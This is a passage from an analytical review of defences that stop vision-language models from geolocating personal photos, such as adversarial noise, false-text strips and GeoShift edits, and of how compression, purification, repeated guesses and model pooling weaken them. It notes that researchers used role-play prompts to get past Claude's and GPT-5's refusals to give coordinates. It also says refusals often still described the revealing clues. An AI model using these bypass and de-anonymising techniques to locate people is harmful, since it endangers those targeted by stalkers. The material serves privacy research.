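| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 → 98.3 | 18.2 → 3.0 | 61.1 → 46.4 | 98.6 → 86.1 | 100 → 94.9 |
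| Qwen3-VL Plus | 98.3 → 100 | 6.9 → 0.0 | 29.8 → 18.2 | 76.3 → 51.4 | 97.4 → 94.6 |

The perturbation cuts street-level accuracy to below 5% on every model. City-level accuracy falls by between a quarter and almost a half, and accuracy within 750 km barely changes. GPT-5's median error on the perturbed photographs was 54 km. Non-experts who searched the web had a median error of 37 km on the whole of DoxBench, so the perturbation takes GPT-5 from far more accurate than these non-experts to roughly as accurate.

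The photos of private places without people gave similar results at street level, where models placed 1% to 4% of them within 1 km of the true location after the diffusion method altered them. Protection was weaker at city level, where GPT-5 still placed 63.4% of these photos within 25 km, down from 78.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 60.4%, down from 80.2%.

The group says its method multiplies the error by up to 11. This matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the photos with people, where the average error rose from 31 to 343 km. The median error on the same photos rose from 18 to 26 km, because a few guesses were very far off while the typical guess was about as good as before.

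#### Which rivals it beats

The same tables cover M-Attack and GeoShield, both at a budget of 8/255, and ReasonBreak. Averaging the protection rates over the five models, and leaving negative values as they are, gives this ranking for the photos with people:

| Method | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 50% | 36% | 11% | 1% |
| GeoShield | 37% | 15% | 4% | −1% |
| ReasonBreak | 57% | 16% | −2% | −3% |
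| Diffusion method | 87% | 36% | 16% | −1% |

At 1 km the diffusion method outperforms GeoShield, ReasonBreak and M-Attack on every model. At 25 km it still outperforms GeoShield and ReasonBreak on every model, but it only ties with M-Attack overall, which did better on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers write that their method consistently outperforms existing defences at 1, 25 and 200 km, but their results for M-Attack do not support this.

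M-Attack's performance is surprising because the attack uses no geographic information. It trailed ReasonBreak in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who ran it for 50 steps, whereas the Fudan group ran it for 200. Such differences in settings can change an attack's ranking even on the same photos.

On photos without people, Claude Opus 4.5 placed the same number of photos within 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km under M-Attack as under ReasonBreak (65, 94, 96 and 97, judging by the percentages). The average errors were 28.37 and 28.32 km. Two unrelated perturbations would rarely agree so closely, so one of the rows may contain a copying error, which makes this comparison less trustworthy than the others.

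#### Refusals and unusable answers

Half of the twenty protection rates behind the 750 km column are negative, including all four for GPT-5. GPT-5's rates may be negative because it gave a location more often for the altered photos, rather than because the noise helped it find the country. It gave a location for 91.1% of the clean photos and 95.8% of those changed by the diffusion method. In both cases, 99.5% of the locations it gave were within 750 km of the correct one, and nearly all were in or near California.

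M-Attack seems to give the best country-level protection on GPT-4.1, where accuracy within 750 km fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, a protection rate of 9%. But the share of usable answers also fell, from 90.2% to 83.0%. Counting only the photos for which GPT-4.1 gave a location, the protection rate is under 2%. An unanswered photo is protected only for the moment, because a stranger can rephrase the question and ask again.

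If the Fudan group had followed the rule of setting negative rates to zero, ReasonBreak's average at 750 km would have been 1% instead of −3%. The group also reports the share of usable answers next to the accuracies, which is more informative than either average.

Claude Opus 4.5 gave coordinates for only 29% of photos when asked directly, so the researchers put a role-play prompt before the DoxBench questions for Claude and GPT-5. Their figures therefore apply to a stranger who uses such a prompt. Without one, the model's refusals would add to the protection, whether or not the photo contains added noise.

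### Why one country-level drop is so much larger than the others

The other two sets of results show no drop comparable to GeoShield's, from 73.4% to 17.5%. The Fudan group's tests help explain this because the group ran GeoShield on two sets of photos and, like Liu and colleagues, used GPT-4.1. The table gives country-level protection rates, first from the original test and then from *Hiding in Plain Sight*. The Gemini model is Gemini 2.5 in the original test and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other.

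| Model | Method | Street View, original test | Street View, Fudan test | DoxBench with people, Fudan test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | M-Attack | 30% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | GeoShield | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Diffusion method | – | 21% | −1% |
| Gemini | M-Attack | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| Gemini | GeoShield | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini | Diffusion method | – | 18% | 5% |

The last step, from 23% to 3% for GeoShield on GPT-4.1, comes from the difference in photos. The Street View set covers 88 countries, many of them small and close to others that look alike, so a perturbed photo can easily lead the model to name the wrong one. A DoxBench photo from Los Angeles would still count as a country-level hit if the model took it for Phoenix or Las Vegas, and few perturbed photos of Californian homes look like they came from outside the western United States. The same happens with GPT-5, where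 GeoShield's country-level rate is 29% on Street View and −8% on DoxBench.

On DoxBench, then, models can still identify the country of a perturbed photograph, but this is only partly true elsewhere. On Street View, the diffusion method cut accuracy within 750 km by 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Its protection rates there were 18% to 27%, far below the 73% to 78% that Liu and colleagues report for GeoShield on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

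The first step, from 73% to 23%, is harder to explain. Both tests used a model of the same name, a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the same number of rounds, step size and three CLIP encoders. The photos were about equally hard, since GPT-4.1 placed 78.0% of the unprotected ones within 750 km in one test and 77.8% in the other. The gap is too large to be chance, even though the Fudan test used only 99 Street View photos.

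M-Attack's rate on GPT-4.1 also fell, from 30% to 10%, about the same proportion as GeoShield's. A faulty copy of GeoShield would not affect M-Attack, so the cause is probably something that affected both attacks, such as the size of the photos, the file format in which the group sent them, or a change to the model offered under the name GPT-4.1. Size is a good candidate because M-Attack weakens as photos get larger. GeoShield held steady up to 640 pixels, the largest size Liu and colleagues tested, so size can explain its drop only if it weakens beyond that, where its small patches cover the photo more thinly.

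The wording of the question can also matter. In Zhu and colleagues' study of false captions, M-Attack's results on Street View scenes convert to a protection rate of 80%, eight times the rate for GPT-4.1 in the Fudan test. But Zhu and colleagues asked for a country rather than coordinates, and they counted a missing answer as a success.

Results depend so much on the set-up that comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers, though the ranking of methods is somewhat steadier than the rates. On GPT-4.1 and Street View, GeoShield's country-level protection rate was about 2.5 times M-Attack's in the original test and 2.3 times in the Fudan test. Wu and colleagues, who developed GeoCloak, found a smaller gap. Their city-level accuracy figures convert to protection rates of 52% for GeoShield and 41% for M-Attack.

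The order can flip with different photos or a different model, however. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, M-Attack was slightly ahead of GeoShield at country level, by two photos out of 99. On the DoxBench photos with people, it was well ahead at 25 km, with an average rate of 36% to GeoShield's 15%. Those photos are more like what people post than street scenes from a camera car, and 25 km matters to someone who wants to hide the town they live in.

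## What weakens or defeats the protection

Most tests of these perturbations cover a simple case, in which a stranger gives one model the exact file that the defence produced, asks once and takes the first answer. In practice, platforms shrink and compress photos, and a stranger can ask again, try several models or wait for a better model.

### Signs that stay readable

Zhang and colleagues searched DoxBench for photos that all seven models still located after ReasonBreak had perturbed the images, and found two. Both contain prominent text that names the place. The lettering includes "1565", "B46" and "Google", so at least one photo probably shows a building sign on a company campus. They explain that a model can read the location from the text instead of reasoning about plants and architecture. ReasonBreak doesn't target the ability to read text, and they expect that defeating it would require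 visible changes to the text.

The figure of two photos out of 500 understates the gap, because a photo counts only if all seven models located it. Judging by the published percentages, InternVL placed about five protected photos in the right census block, so at most about five could have met that condition at street level. o3 alone still placed about 20 in the right block, and a stranger needs only one model that can locate the photo.

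Adversarial noise with a small pixel budget barely affects how well people can read lettering in a photograph. Suppose a sign has dark letters with a pixel value of 30 on a board with a value of 220. Noise with a budget of 16/255 can at most raise the letters to 46 and lower the board to 204, which cuts the contrast from 190 to 158. A person can still read the sign and type the words into a search engine, or run text-recognition software that the noise was not designed to fool.

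A VLM may miss small lettering in a perturbed photo. After GeoShield perturbed the street scene from Setagaya, the model's answer no longer included the phone code "03". The diffusion method blurs small text as a side effect, which probably hides some house numbers. But *Hiding in Plain Sight* lists text-recognition engines that feed a location model among the attacks still to be tested.

Text in an image probably weakens the protection more than the two photos suggest. Of Gemini-3-Flash's reasoning traces for ordinary photos that it placed within 1 km of their true location, 69.2% referred to signage.

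### Compression, resizing and blur

JPEG compression removes fine detail, which often includes adversarial noise. The format divides a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each square as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Suppose the noise makes the pixels in a patch of clear sky alternately 4 steps lighter and 4 steps darker, like a chessboard. The finest pattern in each square then has a strength of about 26. At quality 95, the usual settings round this to the nearest multiple of 10, which is 30, so the noise survives. At quality 50, they round it to the nearest multiple of 99, which is 0, so the noise disappears. Coarser noise survives better because JPEG rounds coarser patterns less heavily.

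Zhang and colleagues saved the photos at quality 95 in all their main tests and repeated one test at 75 and 50. On InternVL, ReasonBreak's tract-level protection rate was 33.3% at quality 95 and 75, and 30.0% at 50, a drop of one photo out of about 30. The block-level rate was 58.3% at all three quality settings.

The conclusion that the noise can survive the processing of major social platforms goes beyond the evidence, which comes from a test of one model and one kind of processing. Another possible explanation for the steady 58.3% is that ReasonBreak shrinks the photo when it cuts it into blocks, removing detail that later compression can't restore. A control with unprotected photos saved at the same quality would help, because compression by itself can make a photo harder to locate.

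Liu and colleagues tested GeoShield against JPEG compression and Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. They plot the results and report that the location error stays well above that of clean photos, even under heavy compression or blur. Heavy blur would make any photo hard to locate, so the useful comparison is with clean photos blurred to the same degree.

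The Fudan group included such a control for the diffusion method. They shrank both protected and unprotected photos to 1,080 pixels and saved them at JPEG quality 85, roughly what a platform might do. They also tried DiffPure, a method for removing adversarial noise. The table gives the percentage of photos each model placed within 1 km and 25 km of the true location, on a subset that seems to contain 30 photos.

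| Model | Processing | Unprotected, 1 km | Protected, 1 km | Unprotected, 25 km | Protected, 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | 20.0 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5 | shrinking and JPEG | 20.0 | 3.3 | 46.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | DiffPure | 6.7 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 23.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | none | 23.3 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | shrinking and JPEG | 23.3 | 10.0 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DiffPure | 20.0 | 13.3 | 46.7 | 33.3 |

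The group write that shrinking and compressing the photos does not weaken the defence and even strengthens it slightly. This is true of the average error, which rose on both models, and of accuracy within 25 km. But the protection got weaker within 1 km, where Claude correctly placed three of the 30 protected photos after processing and none before. Three photos are few, but the method otherwise does best at street level.

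Shrinking a photo may do more harm to pixel noise. Neither GeoShield's nor ReasonBreak's published robustness tests cover it. When a platform reduces a phone photo from 4,032 pixels wide to 1,080, each side shrinks by a factor of 3.7, so about 14 original pixels merge into each new one. Noise that varies from pixel to pixel mostly averages out. The obvious remedy is to shrink the photo to the platform's size before computing the noise, but the user has to know that size, and it may differ between platforms.

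### Cleaning the photo on purpose

A stranger who suspects a perturbation can try to remove it with a tool such as DiffPure, which adds enough random noise to the photograph to mask the perturbation and then removes both.

Cleaning the photos partly worked against the diffusion method. GPT-5's average error on protected photos fell from 194 km to 50 km, and Claude's from 135 km to 43 km. Claude placed none of the protected photos within 1 km before cleaning and four after it. It placed six unprotected photos within 1 km after the same cleaning.

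Cleaning protected photos with DiffPure barely helps GPT-5 locate them, though. It raised the number placed within 25 km only from six to seven, because DiffPure also destroys genuine clues. The far-off guesses disappeared, which lowered the average error, but the model still rarely found the right street.

The Fudan group measure the remaining protection by the deviation, which was 4.75 times that of unprotected photos on GPT-5 and 1.83 times on Claude. Accuracy is a more useful measure. The median error of 5.3 km that the group give for GPT-5 on cleaned, unprotected photos is clearly wrong, because only nine of the model's 26 usable answers were within 25 km. The figure is identical to the median before cleaning, so somebody probably copied it.

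They suggest optimising the perturbation against a model of the cleaning step so that it survives cleaning, but leave this to future work. Purification might weaken GeoShield and ReasonBreak more, since DiffPure was designed for the kind of pixel noise they add, whereas the diffusion method's changes have already been through a similar generator.

### Three guesses instead of one

A stranger can ask for several candidate addresses and compare each with street-level images online. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of multiple guesses by counting an answer as correct if any of three was right. The extra guesses did little to weaken ReasonBreak's protection. Averaged over the seven models, its protection rate at tract level was 39.0% with three guesses and 33.8% with one. At block level, it was 32.9% with three guesses and 33.5% with one.

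However, a rate compares protected with unprotected photos under the same rules, and unprotected photos are also easier to locate with three guesses. The number of photos still located is more relevant to the people in them. The following numbers of photos placed in the right census block are the smallest whole numbers consistent with the published percentages.

| Model | Unprotected, one guess | Protected, one guess | Unprotected, three guesses | Protected, three guesses |
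|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27 | 20 | 37 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 22 | 41 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 23 | 45 | 30 |

At street level, two extra guesses roughly cancel ReasonBreak's protection. With three guesses, the models locate about as many protected photos as they do unprotected ones with a single guess, and GPT-5 locates two more. These counts are reconstructions, and the one-guess and three-guess figures may come from separate runs, but Gemini's three-guess count is close to the 42 that Luo and colleagues reported in their own test.

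The diffusion method has no score that counts all three addresses the DoxBench prompt asks for, because *Hiding in Plain Sight* scores only the first. Its result of less than 5% within 1 km therefore leaves out the second and third addresses, which a stranger would also see.

Refusals don't add much protection against repeated questions either. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to locate unprotected photos, about 94% of the refusals still described the revealing clues in detail and withheld only the coordinates. A stranger could pass the description to a less cautious model.

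### Several models, several photos

Different models may be misled on different photos, so consulting all of them could recover some locations. When the diffusion method protected DoxBench's photos of people, the five models each placed between 0% and 4.3% of them within 1 km. If each model succeeded on different photos, a stranger who checked every first answer would find at most 11.8%. For GeoShield, the total would be between 17% and 55%, depending on how much the models' successes overlap. Consulting all five models could therefore undo much of GeoShield's street-level protection, but far less of the diffusion method's.

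The Fudan group also tested a version in which the stranger does no checking. They gave the written analyses from all five models to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI reasoning model from March 2026, and told it to weigh the evidence instead of taking a vote. The combined answers placed 70.0% of unprotected photos and 33.3% of protected ones within 25 km. Within 1 km, the shares were 16.7% and 10.0%, or five photos and three if the subset again has 30. GPT-5 and Claude alone had placed no protected photos that accurately. The group emphasise that the average error on protected photos was still seven times larger than on unprotected ones.

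They noticed that GPT-5.4 often gave too much weight to clues that the perturbation had corrupted in several models at once. Pooling has this weakness when errors are correlated, because the models' agreement looks like confirmation even if, for example, all five have mistaken a Californian hedge for a Mediterranean one.

Combining several photos from the same post gave a similar result. GPT-5.4 combined the analyses of three photos taken close together, and the table gives the percentages placed within 1 km and 25 km.

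| Model that analysed the photos | Unprotected, 1 km | Protected, 1 km | Unprotected, 25 km | Protected, 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 44.4 |

Three protected photos seem to reveal a little more than one, since Claude on its own placed 26.7% of single protected photos within 25 km. But the evidence is weak. The group describes 50 sets of three photos, but its percentages fit only eight or nine sets, and it gives the distance between the photos as 25 metres in one place and 25 kilometres in another. The distance matters because photos taken 25 metres apart show the same street, so a clue corrupted in one may be intact in the next, while photos taken 25 kilometres apart share little beyond the region.

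Shi and colleagues identify a related problem for defences that steer each photo towards a false location. If three pictures of one garden point to three different countries, a stranger can see that something is wrong and discard the suspicious clues. The researchers propose giving all photos of a place the same false target, which the person protecting them must remember for as long as they keep posting pictures from there.

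### Zooming, cropping and web search

Tools doubled o3's share of precise answers on clean photos. Shi and colleagues found a smaller gain from adding only web search to a plain question. The share of GPT-5-mini's answers within 1 km of the correct location rose from 7.6% to 11.1%, while the share within 25 km fell slightly, from 39.2% to 37.5%. Search seems to help mainly when a photo contains a detail worth looking up, such as the name of a café.

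Zooming could weaken the noise as well as enlarge the clue. When a model cuts out a shop sign 200 pixels wide and enlarges it to 800, the sign fills far more of the encoder's grid of squares, and each pixel of noise becomes a smooth patch 4 pixels wide. GeoShield computes its noise on large crops and on patches at their original size, so it never optimises for small pieces that a model has enlarged. Some of the effect may still carry over, because random cropping makes noise work in many positions and at several sizes.

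Only one test in the three main papers gave a model tools to locate perturbed photos. It used GeoVista, an agent trained for geolocation that can zoom, crop and search the web. The diffusion method raised GeoVista's average error from 57 to 247 km. But GeoVista was a poor locator even without protection, placing just 10.0% of unprotected photos within 25 km, compared with 56.7% for GPT-5. With protection, GeoVista's share was 6.7%, a difference of one photo. The Fudan group acknowledge that GeoVista falls short of stronger models and plan to test better agents.

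They ran the commercial models with default settings and deep reasoning switched on, and Zhang and colleagues also used default settings. None of the three papers, including the one by Liu and colleagues, mentions switching on tools, so the results probably come from models that had to answer from one look at the photo. The papers offer no measurements for the case that should worry a user most, a leading model that can enlarge the background and search for what it finds there.

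### New models and photos that stay online

The protection on a photo stays the same after someone posts it, while the models keep changing. The owner can delete the photo and post a better-protected version, but cannot control copies that others have saved. Anyone with a copy can give it to a new model years later, and one correct answer is enough to reveal where the photo was taken.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made this argument against face cloaking in their 2021 paper, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Face cloaking also changes photos before people post them, but it aims to make a recognition system that trains on the photos learn the wrong features for a face. For location, Shi and colleagues similarly predict that perturbations computed for particular models will become outdated quickly, because reasoning models are developing fast and a stranger can choose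 among many. They did not test any adversarial noise.

The argument about face cloaking applies only partly to photo location. A company that builds a face recogniser from cloaked photos has an interest in defeating the cloak, and can train on cloaked examples until it does. The companies behind GPT-5 or Claude gain little from locating one person's holiday photo. But they have reasons to make their models resist adversarial images in general, because the same kind of noise can mislead an agent that acts on what it sees. Better robustness would also remove the privacy protection. Because GeoShield's code is public, someone who wants to locate photos could use it to protect pictures with known coordinates, then fine-tune an open model on them.

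A photo's location can also stop mattering sooner than a face, which stays recognisable for decades. The location of a beach holiday is much less useful to a stalker after the holiday ends, but a picture of someone's kitchen window can give away their address for as long as they live there.

The published tests cover a short span of models. The newest targets were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 for GeoShield, GPT-5 for ReasonBreak and Claude Opus 4.5 for the diffusion method, all released in 2025. The tests also used the newer GPT-5.4, but only to combine other models' answers.

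The Fudan group's comparison provides a rough check on whether protection weakens against newer models. On DoxBench's photos of people, ReasonBreak's protection rates within 1 km were 47% on GPT-4.1, 49% on GPT-5 and 46% on Claude Opus 4.5. The rates show no decline across these models, which came out over about seven months in 2025. GeoShield's rates on the same photos were 36%, 48% and 12%, with no steady trend. The Fudan group say that GeoShield weakens against newer models with stronger reasoning, which fits its rate on Claude but not on GPT-5.

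GeoShield cut Claude 3.5's country-level accuracy on Street View by 78% in the original paper's test and Claude Opus 4.5's by 18% in a later paper's. Most of the difference probably comes from the set-up, because the reduction for GPT-4.1 shrank almost as steeply between the same two tests.

How well a perturbation works can depend as much on who made the model as on the model's age. In caption tests, M-Attack misled GPT-4o about three times as often as Claude 3.5, although both came out in 2024. A stranger may therefore defeat the protection more easily by switching to another company's model than by waiting for a newer one.

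Even if a perturbation kept working equally well, people could become easier to locate as models improve. Suppose a model places 20% of unprotected photos within 1 km of where they were taken, and a perturbation halves that share to 10%. If a later model places 40% of unprotected photos within 1 km and the perturbation still halves the share, the later model locates 20% of protected photos, the same share the older model located without protection.

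All of these comparisons use new perturbations for each test. Researchers could directly measure how well the protection lasts by storing one set of protected photos and testing the unchanged files on each new model. The Street View and DoxBench sets would work for this, provided the researchers also retest the unprotected versions each time.

### Captions, other photos and people who know the place

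The tests also leave out most of the information that accompanies a photo online. Shi and colleagues assume that the stranger has no caption, name, posting history, time stamp or rough idea of the location. The Fudan group likewise exclude account data and geotags, although they describe a stranger who compares the photo with publicly available context.

A caption such as "five minutes from the new flat, best coffee in Leeds" reveals the city no matter how the photo has been perturbed. GeoSTA's false text misled models about even the most famous landmarks, and a true caption would presumably influence them at least as easily, even if the photo looked more like Lisbon.

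Older photos cause a similar problem. Someone who starts protecting pictures today may have years of unprotected ones on the same account, some showing the same balcony or the same view from a desk. A stranger can work out where an old picture was taken and match it to the new one by eye. Friends at the same party may also post unprotected photos, which the person can't control.

People who already know a place, such as a former partner or a neighbour, can identify it in a perturbed photograph as easily as before, because the perturbation is designed to be invisible to them. The stalker who found Ena Matsuoka in 2019 had no vision-language model and worked from a reflection in her eyes, and noise of 8 steps out of 255 would hardly have changed what he saw.

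## Invisible changes compared with visible edits: protection, image quality and cost

Adversarial noise leaves a shop sign legible to anyone who looks at the photo. Other defences change what the photo shows, by adding false text, rewriting the clues or repainting part of the scene. These edits don't have to transfer between models' encoders, because every model receives the same false evidence.

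### False text in the margin

Zhu and colleagues used GeoSTA, which prints false text in a strip added beside the photo, to make a model place Singapore's Merlion in Malaysia. In the main test, at least 92% of the answers were wrong for every model and photo set.

The text also works on models other than the one it was written for. Sentences refined against GPT-4o misled o3 on 74% of the famous landmarks, and Gemini, Qwen and Claude on 88% to 100%.

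A stranger can tell the model to ignore any text in the picture. When Zhu and colleagues added "Do not read text" to the question, the average share of answers naming the wrong country for famous landmarks fell from 97% to 71%, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 98% to 40%. For Street View scenes, the average stayed at 96%. The models apparently have trouble disregarding a sentence in the picture, especially when the scene offers few other clues to its location.

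Cropping is a more serious problem. *Hiding in Plain Sight* leaves GeoSTA out of its comparisons because, it argues, simple operations such as cropping or resizing defeat it. Neither group tested this, but cropping would clearly work because GeoSTA keeps all the original pixels. Anyone who cuts off the strip recovers the unprotected photo, and a model with a cropping tool could do this without being asked. Resizing is a weaker objection, since the text keeps working until it is too small to read.

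The text can also mislead people. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a platform could label it as anti-AI padding that readers can skip. The label hardly changed how often the text misled the models. On landmarks, o3 named the wrong country for 94% of the photos without the label and 92% with it.

Text inside the scene is harder to crop out. SceneTAP, an older attack that Zhu and colleagues ran for comparison, matches its misleading text to the lighting and perspective of the photo. It made the five models name the wrong country for, on average, 16% of the famous landmarks and 64% of the street scenes.

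### Rewriting the clues: GeoShift

GeoShift also puts false text inside the scene, but mostly by altering things already there. Shi and colleagues have a reasoning model list what must stay the same, such as climate, terrain, vegetation, building density and season, and then pick a false place with the same features. The false place must be a different city, preferably in another state or country, and well known enough for an attacking model to reason about.

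Next, the model lists the small clues it could change, marks each with a box, and plans the edits. It may rewrite a sign or a number plate, swap a small object, or put a new sign on a blank wall. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash image editor carries out the plan. The prompt also includes an instruction to add a faint watermark with the false place and a date. The watermark may differ from its background by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255.

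In one example, GeoShift makes five edits to a San Diego harbour photo so that it appears to have been taken in Sydney. It changes the ship *Surprise* to the *Endeavour*, the word "Berkeley" to "Sydney", and a text about California's tall ship to one about Australia's. It also replaces an American flag with an Australian one and puts Sydney's name in the watermark. With Gemini-3-Flash as the planner, GeoShift made an average of 2.94 edits per photo.

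Shi and colleagues compared GeoShift with three simpler edits on their 525 photos, using their GeoTrace prompts with GPT-5-mini as the attacker. The table gives the percentage of photos located within each distance and two measures of how close the edited photo is to the original, where higher means closer.

| Defence | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | PSNR (dB) | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
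| None | 16.95 | 48.38 | 66.86 | 78.67 | – | – |
| Removing the clues | 10.86 | 44.00 | 63.05 | 75.43 | 30.15 | 0.984 |
| Faint watermark only | 15.62 | 43.62 | 60.19 | 72.38 | 39.99 | 0.991 |
| Free generative editing | 9.52 | 33.90 | 47.81 | 65.33 | 15.78 | 0.944 |
| GeoShift | 2.48 | 9.14 | 15.81 | 35.62 | 33.76 | 0.979 |

GeoShift's protection rate is 85% at street level and 55% at country level, compared with 36% and 4% for removing the clues. If a model weighs all the clues together, removing a street sign leaves the others pointing to the true place. Rewriting the sign adds evidence for another city, and several edits that point to the same city can outweigh the remaining clues.

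The free generative edit had the same false target as GeoShift but no plan. It changed the pictures much more and protected them less, so protection depends on which details change. Adding more edits doesn't guarantee success either. With Gemini-3-Flash as the attacker, photos still located within 1 km had received 2.22 generative edits on average, compared with 1.94 for photos placed more than 200 km from their true locations. Shi and colleagues explain that photos with many distinctive clues prompt more edits but remain harder to disguise.

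The watermark alone protected about seven photos at street level. GeoSTA's claim about the country, printed legibly in the margin with no instruction or justification, misled models on 82% of street scenes. The watermark's faintness probably explains much of the difference, although the attackers also received different prompts.

GeoShift survives ordinary processing well. GPT-5-mini placed 2.48% of the edited photos within 1 km of their true locations both before and after JPEG compression, and 1.33% after the photos were shrunk and enlarged. A rewritten sign is still legible after compression or resizing.

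### When the stranger expects the edits

Shi and colleagues also tested attackers who know how GeoShift works. In the first attack, they tell the model to match the overall look of the scene and rely less on small clues. In the second, they ask for three candidate places and count a success if any is right. In the third, they tell the model to find contradictory clues and drop the suspicious ones.

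| Attack on photos edited by GeoShift | GPT-5-mini, within 200 km | Gemini-3-Flash, within 200 km | Gemini-3-Flash, median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoTrace as before | 15.81% | 21.52% | 1,156 |
| Overall look | 14.48% | 24.00% | 1,048 |
| Three candidates | 41.90% | 34.36% | 715 |
| Dropping contradictory clues | 18.67% | 31.84% | 749 |

At city level, allowing three candidates raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 9.14% to 27.05%, so a stranger could find the true town by checking three places for more than a quarter of the edited photos. At street level, accuracy rose only from 2.48% to 5.14% for GPT-5-mini and from 3.81% to 9.02% for Gemini-3-Flash.

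Dropping the contradictory clues helped Gemini-3-Flash much more than GPT-5-mini. Gemini-3-Flash was also better at locating unprotected photos, which suggests that stronger models may benefit more from this attack. There may be a limit to what the attack can recover, though. A model that identified and ignored every edited clue would have roughly the same evidence as if the clues had been removed from the photo. GPT-5-mini placed 10.86% of such photos within 1 km, compared with 16.95% of untouched ones.

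In 35% of GeoShift's failures, a distinctive combination of features worked like a landmark that small edits couldn't disguise. In the other 65%, the attacking model noticed the contradiction and rejected the false clues. These percentages fit 7 and 13 of the 20 photos that Gemini-3-Flash still placed within 1 km. GeoTrace already asks the model to look for contradictions, so even the ordinary attack was partly prepared for GeoShift.

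### Repainting houses and trees

The Fudan group's diffusion method has an optional extension for people who want to hide the region or country. A segmentation model, which outlines objects, marks houses, trees and plants, because these are the main clues to location in the group's test photos. Stable Diffusion then redraws only the marked areas, a technique called inpainting. It follows a short instruction to change the location, while GeoCLIP's gradient steers the result towards the centre of another region or country.

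With $m$ equal to 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, each denoising step sets the latent to

$$z_t = m\odot\big(z_t^{\text{pred}}-\alpha v_t\big)+(1-m)\odot z_t^{\text{orig}} .$$

Here $z_t^{\text{pred}}$ is the redrawn latent, $v_t$ is the blended gradient, and $z_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the latent of the original photo. The gradient therefore affects only the part of the photo that the model redraws.

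This is nearly the reverse of GeoShift, which keeps the vegetation and rewrites the signs. The choice suits a country-level method, since the analysis of GeoTrace's clues found that plants and climate mostly help a model find the region.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* reports in its introduction that the extension cuts country-level accuracy to 20%. In the detailed results, that figure is for the baseline, inpainting without GeoCLIP, on the weakest of the five models. The table shows the percentage of Street View photos for which each model named the right country.

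| Model | Unprotected | Plain inpainting | Inpainting guided by GeoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 65 | 20 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 40 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87 | 35 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84 | 30 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 37 | 52 |

The guided version protects less on every model here. The Fudan group present it as a compromise, because plain inpainting alters structures more freely and scores worse on image quality. On the Californian DoxBench photos the guided version protected better on average, with models still naming the correct country 73% of the time, against 80% for plain inpainting. In the introduction, the group also claim a region-level accuracy of 0%. The guided method achieves this in some Street View results, but accuracy on the unprotected photos was only 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

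The extension is meant to let users choose how much to hide. On DoxBench, 94% of the named countries were still correct with the region-level setting, compared with 73% with the country-level setting. On Street View, the average was 42% with both, so someone who wanted to hide only the region would have hidden the country as often as with the country-level setting.

### A true photo or a false one

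Shi and colleagues compared GeoShift only with other edits, so it has not been tested against invisible noise under the same conditions. At street level, its 85% is close to the diffusion perturbation's average of 87% on DoxBench. At country level, its 55% is well within the range of results for noise, but those results varied too much between tests for a fair comparison.

Invisible noise doesn't mislead a friend who looks at the photo, but it only works if the target model's encoder responds much as the surrogate models' encoders do, and a company can change its encoder at any time. Visible edits to a sign work on any model that reads it, and on a person who types its words into a search engine. But the edits need to be consistent with the rest of the scene. A model may disregard a Sydney street sign if it detects eucalyptus trees and Californian kerbs in the same picture.

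Edits also make the photo a false record. This matters little for a picture of coffee, but a lot for a photo that may later be used as evidence of damage or of an event. A convincing false address could send a stalker to somebody else's street, and an invented number plate could belong to a real car. Shi and colleagues discuss how others might misuse their attack, but not these risks of the defence. With GeoSTA, viewers can at least see from the label that the information is false. A platform could label GeoShift's edits too, but strangers would then also know to distrust the signs.

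### How the pictures look

The usual score for image quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}} ,$$

where MSE is the mean squared change of the pixel values. GeoShift's 33.76 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 5 steps out of 255, and free generative editing's 15.78 dB to about 41.

The formula also sets a minimum PSNR for noise. With a budget of 8/255, the MSE can't exceed $8^2$, so the PSNR can't fall below 30.1 dB. At 16/255 the minimum is 24.0 dB. A photo edited to show the wrong flag over the wrong ship can have a higher PSNR than a noisy photo in which every detail is true, because PSNR averages over the whole picture and an edited sign covers very little of it.

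CLIP similarity also doesn't reliably reflect what people see. GeoShift's photos score 0.979 against their originals, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 0.42 for GeoShield's photos, even though people see the same scene in them as in the originals.

Comparing captions is more useful, because it shows whether software can still describe the photo. For GeoShield, Liu and colleagues report a ROUGE score, which measures shared wording, of 0.29 between captions of the original and the protected photo. Identical wording would score 1, but two captions of the same untouched photo would also differ, so 0.29 means little without that baseline. The Fudan group had GPT-5 caption photos before and after their diffusion perturbation, and the accuracy score fell only from 10 to 9.83. This is encouraging, but the scores could come from a sample of just six pictures.

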